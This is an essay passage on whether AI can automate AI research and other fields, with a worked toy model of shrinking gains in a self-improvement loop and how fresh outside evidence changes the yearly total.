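In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that choosing questions and inventing new fields matter more than proof, and he sees little evidence that AI can do either. Patel argues that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less, because mathematicians want to understand, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. Patel also describes AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer, the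 design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If so, the lack of new components in the models' *TasteVal* submissions may matter less than it seems, because combining known ideas can be enough for a major advance.

Patel is probably right that persistent work on well-defined problems goes further in AI research than in mathematics. But AI research has no equivalent of Lean. Results from a training run are noisy and may not hold at a larger scale, and "a better model" has no formal definition, so researchers use proxies such as lower loss or higher benchmark scores. Patel also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, soon after it automates AI research. Reed disputes that last step, and the success in mathematics doesn't settle the dispute, because most fields have worse quality signals than either mathematics or AI research.

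### An illustration: shrinking gains and fresh evidence

Suppose a loop's first round produces one unit of real improvement, and each later round produces 0.9 times as much as the round before. After n rounds the total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1) = 10 · (1 − 0.9^n)

The total is 6.5 after 10 rounds and 9.0 after 22, and it never exceeds 10. If a faster computer runs the rounds in minutes instead of weeks, the loop approaches this limit sooner, but the limit stays the same. The score can obscure the limit. If the score rose by one unit every round, it would show a gain of 50 after 50 rounds, while the real gain would be just under 10.

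The figure of 0.9 is invented, and the limit is very sensitive to it. The limit is 20 if the factor is 0.95 and 100 if it is 0.99, and there is no limit if the factor is 1 or above. In *MetaRSI*, the factor averaged about 0.6 over five rounds, though gains would shrink anyway when scores are near the top of a benchmark. Nobody has a good estimate of the factor for the research loop inside an AI company, and unsurprisingly, well-informed people disagree. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

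Now suppose that the gains shrink only because the quality signal decays, and that new evidence from outside the loop repairs the signal completely, so that the next round again gains one unit. If such evidence arrives every quarter, the total real gain after a year is:

| Rounds a year | No fresh evidence | Fresh evidence every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 52 | 10.0 | 29.8 |
| 360 | 10.0 | 40.0 |

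Running thirty times as many rounds raises the year's gain by about 40% without fresh evidence and makes it 3.7 times as large with fresh evidence, so speed and outside evidence each add more when combined. But once the rounds are fast, the supply of evidence limits the gain. At 360 rounds a year, doubling the number of rounds adds almost nothing, while getting the evidence twice as often raises the gain from 40 to 79.

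Outside evidence would rarely repair a signal completely, and it can't help if the gains shrink because good ideas are running out. If each quarter started with only 80% of the previous quarter's first gain, even a very fast loop would never exceed 50 units in total. The time needed to collect outside evidence also varies. A full-scale training run can show within weeks or months whether a change to the training method still helps, but a hospital may need years to learn whether a model's medical advice kept patients healthier.
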